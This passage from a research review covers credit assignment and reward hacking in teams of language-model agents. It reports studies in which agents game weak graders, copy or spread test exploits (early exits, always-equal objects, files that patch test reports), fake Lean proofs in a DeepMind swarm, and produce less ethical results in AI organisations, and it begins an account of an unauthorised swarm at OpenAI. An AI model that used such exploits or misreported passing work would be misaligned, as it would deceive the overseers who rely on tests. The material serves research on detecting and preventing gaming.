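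The second term is hard to measure because it describes something that did not happen. Measuring it in a physical environment would require resetting the world and trying again. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), researchers therefore estimated these outcomes and kept doing so with teams of language models, where it is unnecessary. These teams work through text, so a designer can restore the record up to a given message, replace that message, and rerun the team from there.

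Reruns take computing time, and a conversation with 20 messages and four alternatives for each would need 80 partial reruns. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to using counterfactual credit against free-riding, and proposes building most comparisons from attempts already produced in training. *COSAC* (2026) deals with agents that work one after another. It fits a model that adds up the agents' contributions, and it samples continuations from the current agents, so that an early agent also gets credit for its effect on later ones.

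### Lazy agents in teams of language models

Zhang and colleagues studied two agents that solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks up the problem and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two share one model's weights but have different instructions. The existing training method, ReMA, gave every turn in the conversation the same credit, based on the final answer.

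To find out whether each agent contributed, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and measured how much the model's predictions of the next message changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. It often returned a blank message, or copied or summarised what the planner had written.

Zhang and colleagues trace this mainly to the training formula, which divided the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation to avoid favouring long conversations. If two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six, a turn in the shorter one has three times as much effect on the model, all else being equal. Blank and copied messages tended to appear in shorter conversations early in training, so the formula reinforced them more strongly whenever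 the answer was correct.

When the agents answered correctly, the formula worked somewhat like a penalty per turn, though nobody had told them to save effort or set a penalty for using it. The fault was in how training turned the score into changes to the model, not in the score itself, since the researchers wanted correct answers.

The researchers removed the division, added a reward for influence on the next message, and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when that work was misleading. The table shows average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks.

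| Size of model | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, revised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion weights | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Training the pair with ReMA helped, but the pair still did worse than a single trained agent. The revised pair did better than both. Removing the division was not enough by itself. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller revised model scored 52.3% with the reward for influence and 45.3% without it. However, influence is another proxy, since a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a correct calculation. This reward is therefore safer alongside a reliable check of the final answer than alone.

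### Precise credit for a faulty score

These methods try to measure what each agent contributed to the team's score, not whether the score is any good. Suppose the support desk's true value depends on the whole team's work, so that *V* = 2√(*M*·*U*), where *M* is the total effort spent on real tickets and *U* is the total spent on underlying causes. One agent closes ten real tickets, a second spends ten units fixing causes, and a third makes 20 sham closures. The closure count is 30 and the true value is 20. The default action for the difference rewards is to do nothing.

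| Agent | Full team count | Difference reward from the count | Difference reward from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes real tickets | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Fixes causes | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Makes sham closures | 30 | 20 | 0 |

With the full team count, all three agents get the same reward. The difference reward distinguishes between them, but it gives the most to the agent that contributed nothing and the least to one of the two that made the desk valuable. If it were calculated from the true value instead, it would rank them correctly, with the two useful agents getting 20 each because the desk is worth nothing if either is missing. A *Shapley value*, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled, would split the 20 between the two useful agents and give the third nothing. Applied to the ticket count, however, it would produce the same 10, 0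 and 20 as the difference reward.

Over a long enough period, the team count gives each agent the same incentives as the difference reward, because the two differ only by an amount that the agent's own choice does not affect. That amount adds noise to the team count, so better credit assignment should help agents learn faster, including when they are learning that sham closures increase their reward.

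A Stanford University student project, Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, produced a result that seems to contradict this. Park trained teams of three language-model agents to solve programming problems. A smaller, weaker model read their conversation and code and gave a score between 0 and 1, without seeing the tests that showed whether the code worked. Park kept the models and problems the same and changed how the score reached each agent.

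In one version, each agent received the full team score. In another, the grader scored each agent separately. A third used a form of COMA, in which an agent's reward was the team's score minus the score after replacing only that agent's contribution with a fresh one. The table shows the results on 50 new problems, averaged over five training runs. The gap, shown with its standard error, is the grader's score minus the true pass rate.

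| Training reward | True pass rate | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Full team score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The grader was easy to fool: it gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.73 for working ones, and praised teams for clear discussion and peer review even when their code failed every test. Teams with counterfactual credit still gained almost nothing from its mistakes. Separate grades were no better than a shared score, so the improvement did not come from simply giving each agent its own score.

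One possible explanation is how Park calculated the counterfactual. The method replaced one agent's messages and left everyone else's unchanged. If an agent's cheerful remarks led its colleagues to make similar ones, the colleagues' remarks stayed in the record and the first agent got no credit for them. Gaming that spreads through a conversation would receive little credit under this rule. A method such as *COSAC*, which includes an agent's effect on later agents, might restore that credit.

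Alternatively, the teams with counterfactual credit may simply have learned less from the grader. Park describes the credit as multiplying each agent's training signal, and differences between two similar scores tend to be small. The project gives no results for untrained agents on the new problems, which would help settle this. The gap between the rules is several times the noise for separate grades and about two and a half times the noise for the full team score, but it comes from one pair of models and has not been peer reviewed. The result is a good reason to test the theoretical prediction on other teams, but it is not enough evidence to recommend counterfactual credit as a cure for gaming.

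Park also looked for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with an untrained one. The grader's score for the teams of three changed by at most 0.03. Park takes this as a sign of little free-riding, since no team relied on a single member. It could also mean that none of the three agents contributed much that an untrained agent couldn't.

### Mixing team and individual rewards

Designers can combine the two kinds of score. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be an agent's own score, *S* the team's total and τ the weight on the team, between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is then

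$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,s_i + \tau S$$

Passing on the hard ticket raises the agent's own score by 1 and lowers the team's by 1. With weight τ on the team score, the agent's reward changes by 1 − 2τ, so passing the ticket on lowers its reward when τ is above one half. A sham closure adds 1 to both scores, so it adds 1 to the reward whatever the weight. Mixing the scores can therefore correct how agents treat each other, but not a fault that both scores contain.

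Current systems often mix other things. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the reward for the planner in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards the result of the whole task, the second rewards the planner for using several workers at once, and the third rewards subtasks that the workers finish. The two extra terms help a planner that has not yet learned to delegate, but a planner could game them by starting workers it doesn't need or setting them trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces the weights on these terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counts. This removes the incentive to game them, but the planner may keep habits it has already learned.

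Other systems in the same review reward a worker for a tool call only when the final result is good, rather than whenever the call runs without an error. This stops workers from earning reward through pointless calls, but it makes each worker's reward depend on other agents again, because a useful call earns nothing if another agent spoils the result.

Agents could, in principle, also influence each other's training rewards. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, each agent learns a function that gives rewards to the others.

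### AI organisations

Teams can behave differently from single agents even when nobody scores their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents using the same model on the same tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

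Ten of the twelve tasks were for a simulated consultancy. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. In one, a bank wanted to make more money from lending and pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poor households that paid late fees. Managers, specialists and interns discussed the request by email, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to simulate their discussion.

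The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work and programmers approved each other's code. One task called for a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views, from a dataset where false stories tended to attract more. The other called for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

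AI judges scored each consultancy proposal for its business value and for how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The researchers ran the software and measured either views and false stories or costs and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's average minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated the tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5.

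| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business measure and worse on ethics in all three settings. Refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. A single agent sometimes declined to write a proposal, which earned it a high ethics score, whereas members of a team stopped emailing colleagues who refused and carried on without them. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

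Shen and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same goal, so a difference in goals cannot explain the gap. Free-riding and faulty credit assignment cannot explain it either, because nobody trained the agents on the results. The goal still mattered, since the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted. As they told a larger share of the consultancy agents to ignore ethics, the proposals became less ethical and more profitable.

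Judging by the transcripts, dividing the work was probably the main cause. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Single agents saw the whole problem. In the software tasks, requirements that the manager left out of a ticket tended to go unmet.

One pair of runs on the news task shows how this could happen. The single agent's program lowered the rank of stories that were likely to be false. Its 50 recommendations were 20% false stories and drew 2.7 million views. In the team, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the stories most likely to be false at the top. The team's recommendations were 88% false stories and drew 4.1 million views. The second agent may not have been pursuing views, because the same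 ordering would be correct for a list of stories that human moderators should check, in which case a misunderstanding raised the proxy by accident.

Some agents also received information but did not act on it. Consultancy agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later discussions. In another news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without comment. Better communication alone would not have prevented either failure.

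The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers read transcripts, but they did not run a version in which every agent saw the whole task, or one that repeated the ethical requirements in every ticket. Such tests could distinguish the effect of narrow roles from the effect of lost information. The researchers varied the consultancy's structure, size and lines of communication across 90 organisations, which made little difference to the gap. However, the agents in all of these organisations had separate roles. The paper's introduction refers to experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the gap, but the paper does not report any such experiments.

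Teams may also have done more damage because they searched more widely. On the sepsis task, 24 of 50 single-agent runs with Opus 4.1 used the simplest kind of prompt, while teams tried more varied methods. A team that searches more widely is more likely to find a low-cost policy that misses sick patients. Larger software teams also got better business results than single agents but scored lower on ethics.

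The gap depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no overall gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost closed in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. It did not change on the news task, where the single agent's ethics score improved by 0.213, far more than in the other two settings.

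## How gaming spreads from one agent to another

In the teams Shen and colleagues studied, results could become less ethical without any member learning misconduct from another. But agents that share a workspace can read each other's work, including any gaming that earned credit. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether agents learn gaming this way.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained agents to game a weak checker, then had them work with agents that had not had this training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a Harvard Business School preprint dated 20 November, Vaid (2026) used models as their developers had released them and told every agent not to cheat.

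### Training an agent to game its tests

Hu and colleagues' agents wrote Python programs for hard competition problems. A standard testing program ran each submission and reported a pass or a fail. It loaded the agent's files along with the tests, so an agent's code could interfere with the testing. The researchers looked for three exploits: ending the test run before it could record a failure, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, and adding a file that changes failures to passes in the report.

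A program could pass this checker either by working correctly or by using an exploit. To tell the two apart, the researchers used a strict second checker that played no part in training. It ran each program in isolation, without the testing program, and compared its answers with the correct ones as plain text, which defeats all three exploits. They counted a submission as gamed only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak checker and failed the strict one. They read 400 of the submissions they had counted as gamed and agreed with the label every time. The count misses other kinds of gaming. For example, some of the trained models wrote the expected answers directly into their code, which can satisfy both checkers.

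To produce the habit, Hu and colleagues trained four small open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the exploits and described them as misconduct. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the weak checker. All four learned to game it. The researchers chose two as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly altered the test report, and the other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the run early.

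To spread gaming to other agents, a model needed both the documents, which taught it the exploits, and the reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for using them. Models with only one of the two rarely passed the weak checker, and agents that saw their work gamed at most 2.1% of new submissions.

### What clean agents copied

Fourteen other models then each acted as a new teammate. Each received three, five or ten of a source's submissions to other problems and wrote a program for a new one. The instructions described the examples as team solutions that had passed the automated tests, and did not forbid gaming. For seven of these models, the table gives the percentage of new submissions that were gamed.

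| Model | Altered report, 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

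A low rate can mean that a model refuses to use an exploit, or that it doesn't recognise it or can't reproduce it. Hu and colleagues suggest that both happened. Inability plausibly explains the low rates of some of the weaker open models, but not that of GPT-5.5.

Agents copied the altered report more often than the early exit. The researchers think this is because a file that changes the report looks like a reusable testing tool, whereas a program that quits has nothing to do with the problem. Agents were also told in their instructions that any extra files would load automatically before the tests ran, which may have contributed.

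### Feedback, plans and shared memory

Some models that ignored the examples on their first attempt used them after failing. In another experiment, agents whose first attempt failed saw the error report and could try again for up to eight rounds. With ten examples of the altered report, GPT-5.5 gamed at least one later attempt on 24.9% of the problems it had initially failed, and Sonnet 4.6 did so on 19.2%. These rates varied a lot between runs but were far above the first-attempt rates.

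The rate for Opus 4.7 fell instead, to 17.9%, but the two figures are not comparable. Opus 4.7 had usually passed the checker on the first attempt by gaming it, so the problems left for the feedback rounds were mostly ones it had not gamed.

Gaming also passed from planners to coders. The two sources had learned their exploits by writing code, but when Hu and colleagues asked them to write plans for other agents, they put the exploits into the plans. In about 72% of its plans, the Qwen source told the coder to game the tests, nearly always openly. The Gemma source, however, presented the exploit as a legitimate step in about a third of its gaming plans.

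A model that resists gaming in example code may not resist it in a plan, and vice versa. Llama-3.3-70B copied nothing from ten examples of the altered report, but it gamed 16.0% of problems after a single plan from the Qwen source and 40.9% when the planner could revise its plan after each failure. Opus 4.7, which copied code most often in the table, gamed 6.4% after a single plan. With a clean planner, no model gamed more than 1.0% of problems. Example code shows a coder what somebody else did, but a plan is an instruction, so following a bad plan may depend more on obedience than on imitation.

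In each of the shared-memory experiment's twelve rounds, a source agent and a clean agent worked separately on the same new problem. The clean agent could consult both agents' submissions and test results from earlier rounds. Opus 4.7 gamed 28.7% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed 14.0% and GPT-5.5 gamed none. Copying may have been less common here than in the first experiment because the memory also contained the clean agents' own honest work.

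### When gaming grows along a chain

Hu and colleagues arranged six clean agents in a chain to test whether gaming could outlast its source. The first agent saw the source's passing submissions, the second saw the first agent's, and so on. On the full set of problems, honest solutions usually displaced the gamed ones. The exploits lasted longer on hard problems, defined as those a clean agent solved in at most half of its attempts.

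A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose a small fraction *x* of one agent's passing submissions are gamed, and the next agent sees *k* of them, chosen at random. The chance that exactly one of the *k* is gamed is about *kx*, and the chance of two or more is small enough to ignore. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent produces a gamed pass after seeing one gamed example, and let *u*₀ be the probability that it passes without gaming when it sees none. Each attempt then produces a gamed pass with probability of about *kx*θ₁ and an ungamed one with probability of about *u*₀. The gamed fraction of the submissions that go to the next agent is

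$$x' \approx \frac{k x \theta_1}{u_0 + k x \theta_1} \approx R\,x, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Hu and colleagues call *R* the propagation factor. Like the reproduction number of a disease, it separates growth from decline at one. If each agent sees five examples and θ₁ is 0.1, the results depend on how often agents succeed honestly:

| Honest success rate *u*₀ | *R* | Gamed fraction at the start | After six agents |
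|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1% | about 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1% | about 0.06% |

The agents in both rows are equally willing to copy an exploit. The more capable ones supply more honest solutions, so the next agent is less likely to see a gamed one. But greater capability can also make an agent better at reproducing the exploit, which raises θ₁. Harder targets raise *R* by making honest passes rarer.

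The formula assumes that every agent in the chain responds the same way and that none games without an example. It also applies only while gamed work is rare. An agent that ignores a single gamed example among five may copy the exploit when four of the five contain it, so gaming can still spread through a chain with *R* below one if it is common at the start.

Hu and colleagues estimated *R* for two Gemini models by giving them one gamed example and four honest ones. The only estimate above one was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34), for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the gamed example included comments justifying the exploit. Gaming did grow in that model's chains. Without the comments, the estimate was below one.

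Such comments became more common along the chains, and an AI judge found them more persuasive. Later agents also put the early exit inside otherwise normal code. Ten examples from the original Gemma source led Qwen3-235B to game 15.6% of its submissions, while ten from the sixth agent led it to game 87.1%. Nobody had asked the agents to make the exploit more convincing. The comments probably explain some of the increase, but the more ordinary-looking code may also have contributed.

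The researchers also tested dilution by mixing extra honest solutions into the pool that supplied each agent's examples. They calculated that growth should stop when about 53% of the candidate submissions came from this extra supply. Gaming grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, it had disappeared from all three chains by the third agent. This supports the formula better than the estimates alone do, because only the supply of honest work changed. However, the test covered only one model and a few chains.

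### How coordinators favour the gaming agent

An agent that games its tests can gain influence even if nobody copies it. In one experiment, a coordinator assigned each problem to one of four coders, which were a source agent and three clean agents. The coordinator had to get as many problems solved correctly as possible at low cost, and it could see the coders' earlier code and how often each had passed the weak checker.

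Several of the coordinators chose the source more often than an otherwise similar model without the gaming habit. Several of these still did so after Hu and colleagues removed all information about cost and size. The coordinators relied on a pass rate that the source had inflated, though they had not taken up gaming themselves. If the group shares its code, giving the source more work also gives the other agents more gamed examples to read.

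The researchers then showed an agent four candidates with their test results, one from a source and three from clean coders, and asked it to write a final answer. On problems where only the source had passed, Opus 4.7 delivered a gamed answer 23.1% of the time with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 34.5% of the time with Qwen and 12.8% with Gemma, while several models never delivered a gamed answer. As in the chains, honest work that passed the tests displaced the exploit, and no model's rate exceeded 0.9% when at least one clean coder had also passed.

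### How the first cheat appears

Vaid gave agents programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built by altering the tests of existing problems. In the version Vaid mainly used, the tests expect a wrong answer in one case, so any program that passes must have departed from the specification. Vaid told agents not to change the tests or write code specially for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

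This puts agents in the same position as the support-desk agent with a target of twelve tickets. In Hu and colleagues' notation, *u*₀ is zero and *R* is undefined, because there are no honest passes, only gamed ones.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. He then placed them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of submissions. The checker labelled each submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated (133 of 408), even though the record was still empty, so there was nobody to copy.

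Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who worked in a team with an empty record and did not read the sentence. The two groups differed in more than the sentence, but the second group's rate of 6% is close to the 7% for agents who worked alone without reading it, so being in a team seems to have made little difference by itself.

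Zhong and colleagues had already found that small changes in the wording of instructions greatly affect how often models cheat on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 1% to 92% of one set of problems, depending on how firmly they instructed it to put the specification first.

### What happened after agents saw a cheat

In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Teams whose records contained only honest work may have had problems that were less tempting to cheat on.

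A later experiment avoids this difficulty. Vaid planted the cheats and varied how many the agents could see.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's rate without an example of a cheat was 44% here, not 4%, so the example made less difference than the first comparison suggests. One example still more than doubled Luna's rate and raised GPT-4.1's more than ninefold. Additional examples added much less.

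Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated.

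### Permission or method

When a cheat is accepted, other agents might infer that the group tolerates cheating, or they might simply learn how to do it. Vaid considers both explanations, and his experiments with Luna allow a rough comparison.

| What the agent saw | No information about acceptance | Information about acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat by a teammate | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

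These four results come from three experiments with somewhat different set-ups, so the exact gaps between them aren't reliable. But neither explanation alone can account for all four. Agents cheated considerably more often when they had only a sign that someone had approved of cheating (top right) or only a method to copy (bottom left). The method seems to have raised the rate of cheating more.

"Permission" may also be the wrong word for what the acceptance sentence conveyed. The sentence specified which result counted, so it may have worked as a target. However, a target cannot explain why GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86% to 44% when Vaid left the acceptance in place but added a note admitting that the test was faulty. The cheat would still have earned the same acceptance. Some agents may have taken the original label as evidence that the test was right, or that working around it was legitimate.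 This explains less of Luna's copying, which fell only from 95% to 81%.

Vaid's other evidence for permission is weaker. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but he points out that such reasoning can omit the real causes of behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' audit, the Gemma source's reasoning hid the exploit every time. Vaid also trained a probe to detect a signal of permission in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 means someone had told the model it could cheat, the signal was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw an unlabelled one, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

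In one early experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat with no stated author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference, which counts against the idea that agents copy a cheat because they take it as permission. Vaid later found that agents copied cheats written by other agents more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84), so how an example is written can matter as much as who is said to have written it.

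Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to buy office supplies under an environmental rule. An agent could break the rule just by choosing a cheaper supplier, so there was no technique to learn from its peers. Agents still often broke the rule when they learned what had happened to a peer, such as being fined or escaping an audit. The behaviour of other agents, or its consequences, can therefore make an agent less likely to follow a rule without teaching it a technique.

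Agents may also cheat because they learn that honest work fails. On one problem, Vaid showed agents the code of six honest teammates, all of whom had failed the faulty test. This raised cheating from 0% to 14%, although nothing the agents saw explained how to cheat or suggested that cheating was approved. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, a target that could not be met legally had a similar effect on the wage-setting agents, though they had to discover for themselves that it was impossible.

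### New tasks and large networks

Vaid next tested whether agents would cheat again without a new example. After a first problem, the agents received a second one with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat with the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

The gap nearly disappeared, with rates of 39% and 32%, when a fresh agent took over and could read only the first agent's notes. The models' weights never changed, so the influence must have come through the text of the conversation, and most of it was lost in the handover. This influence is much less persistent than a habit learned in training, like the one Hu and colleagues gave their sources.

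The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating by the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from the honest agents slowed the spread.

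No agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem. The evidence that gaming spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single problem, and Vaid does not explain why agents cheated on that one but not the other. The result also suggests that having many agents is not enough for gaming to spread.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained their sources to game, so both studies are better evidence of what follows a first exploit than of how often one appears. The exception is the first round of Vaid's team experiments, where a third of the agents cheated without seeing an example. But every problem had a faulty test, which made that rate much higher than it would be on problems an honest agent can solve. Vaid used only programming problems, and most of his detailed results come from Luna alone. His paper has not been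 peer reviewed, and he discloses a stake in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations of companies.

### Why the model rankings differ

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model he tested cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gamed up to 84.9% of its submissions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gamed almost none.

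The results are compatible because the two studies tested different versions of these companies' models and gave them different instructions. Vaid prohibited cheating and offered a way to stop, while Hu and colleagues did neither, so an agent that used a teammate's exploit broke no explicit rule. The exploits also differed. Those in Hu's study interfered with the testing program, while Vaid's agents mainly had to produce one wrong answer.

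The option to stop may help some models more than others. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to flag an impossible task for a human, and GPT-5's cheating on one set of software problems fell from 54% to 9%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on about half of them, was much smaller. Opus 5.5's clean record on Vaid's problems may therefore be due to changes in the model as well as to his instructions. It did take some of the planted opportunities to cheat in CheatBench. Running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on Vaid's problems, with and without his prohibition, would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the instructions.

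## Two swarms that gamed their checkers

Hu and colleagues and Vaid mostly supplied the first exploit themselves. In two cases from 2026, agents in large groups found exploits on their own and shared them with the others. Researchers often call a group of agents a *swarm* if its members work in parallel and can exchange messages or files. Google DeepMind set up one of the swarms to see how agents collaborate. The other formed without permission during a test at OpenAI and attacked an outside company.

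### A race to prove conjectures

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described the first case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a paper dated 3 September 2026. They asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The statements ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures. According to tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions but different mathematical personas.

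The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. The researchers told them to collaborate, but each problem locked permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The instructions also banned cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass verification would be detected and earn no credit.

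The checker was much weaker than this warning implied. It looked for a few forbidden words, compared the fixed parts of each file with a template and confirmed that the file compiled, but it did not test the statement being proved.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. The rest were harder. The checker misread the format of an answer from an agent called prover-theta. While working around this, the agent found a more serious flaw that let it change the meaning of a problem without changing the text. It could then "prove" an open conjecture by turning it into something trivial. Other agents opened the library to learn proof techniques, found the false proofs and worked out how to make their own. The swarm claimed the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

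Paglieri and colleagues counted nine agents that cheated readily and five that cheated after first refusing. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed the exploit. The agents that cheated were therefore 14% of the swarm but 37% of the 38 that knew about the exploit. This run doesn't show what the other 62 would have done if they had noticed it.

A small minority of agents was enough because cheating was quick. In the honest phase, the swarm spent about 154 minutes of agent time on each solved problem (100 agents for 57 minutes, divided by 37 problems). The 14 cheating agents needed at most 11 minutes of agent time for each false proof, although the problems were harder.

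### Why some agents changed their minds

The five converts had two reasons to switch to cheating. They could see in the library that other agents' false proofs had passed, and one agent concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The locking rule also put honest agents at a disadvantage. If the 34 problems were claimed at a steady rate and in random order, an agent that needed another 20 minutes for an honest proof would have only about a one in four chance of finishing before its problem was claimed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes agents that switched after cheats repeatedly claimed the problems they were working on.

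In the coffee market, by contrast, an audit warning stopped the inflated trades in all three runs. Those agents had no evidence that the auditor was imaginary, whereas the mathematical agents could check the threat against the library. The DeepMind prohibition may have failed partly because it came with a prediction the agents could see was false. But the nine agents that cheated readily may not have needed such evidence.

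### Objections that nobody read in time

One of the 24 objectors, prover-beta, examined the library, warned three other agents privately and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the exploit worked but did not submit a false proof. It reported the flaw to the organisers, posted a public warning and quit. Some objectors and some converts suggested ways to repair the checker.

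None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until after the run. They also had no way to remove a false proof from the library or dispute another agent's claim. Some warnings came too late to help anyway. When prover-rho posted its public warning, it reported that all the problems had already been claimed.

The objectors may have had selfish as well as ethical reasons, because every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. One objector demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems, which would have been fair but would also have given it another chance to score. Prover-rho's decision to quit is harder to explain by self-interest.

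Clark, The Next Web and tbreak all take the same counts from one paper, so their agreement does not confirm that Paglieri and colleagues classified every agent correctly. The Next Web and tbreak also report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The agents shared a model and core instructions, so differences between models cannot explain the split. Personas, chance and what each agent read are more likely causes.

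### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It intended them to work in isolation. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

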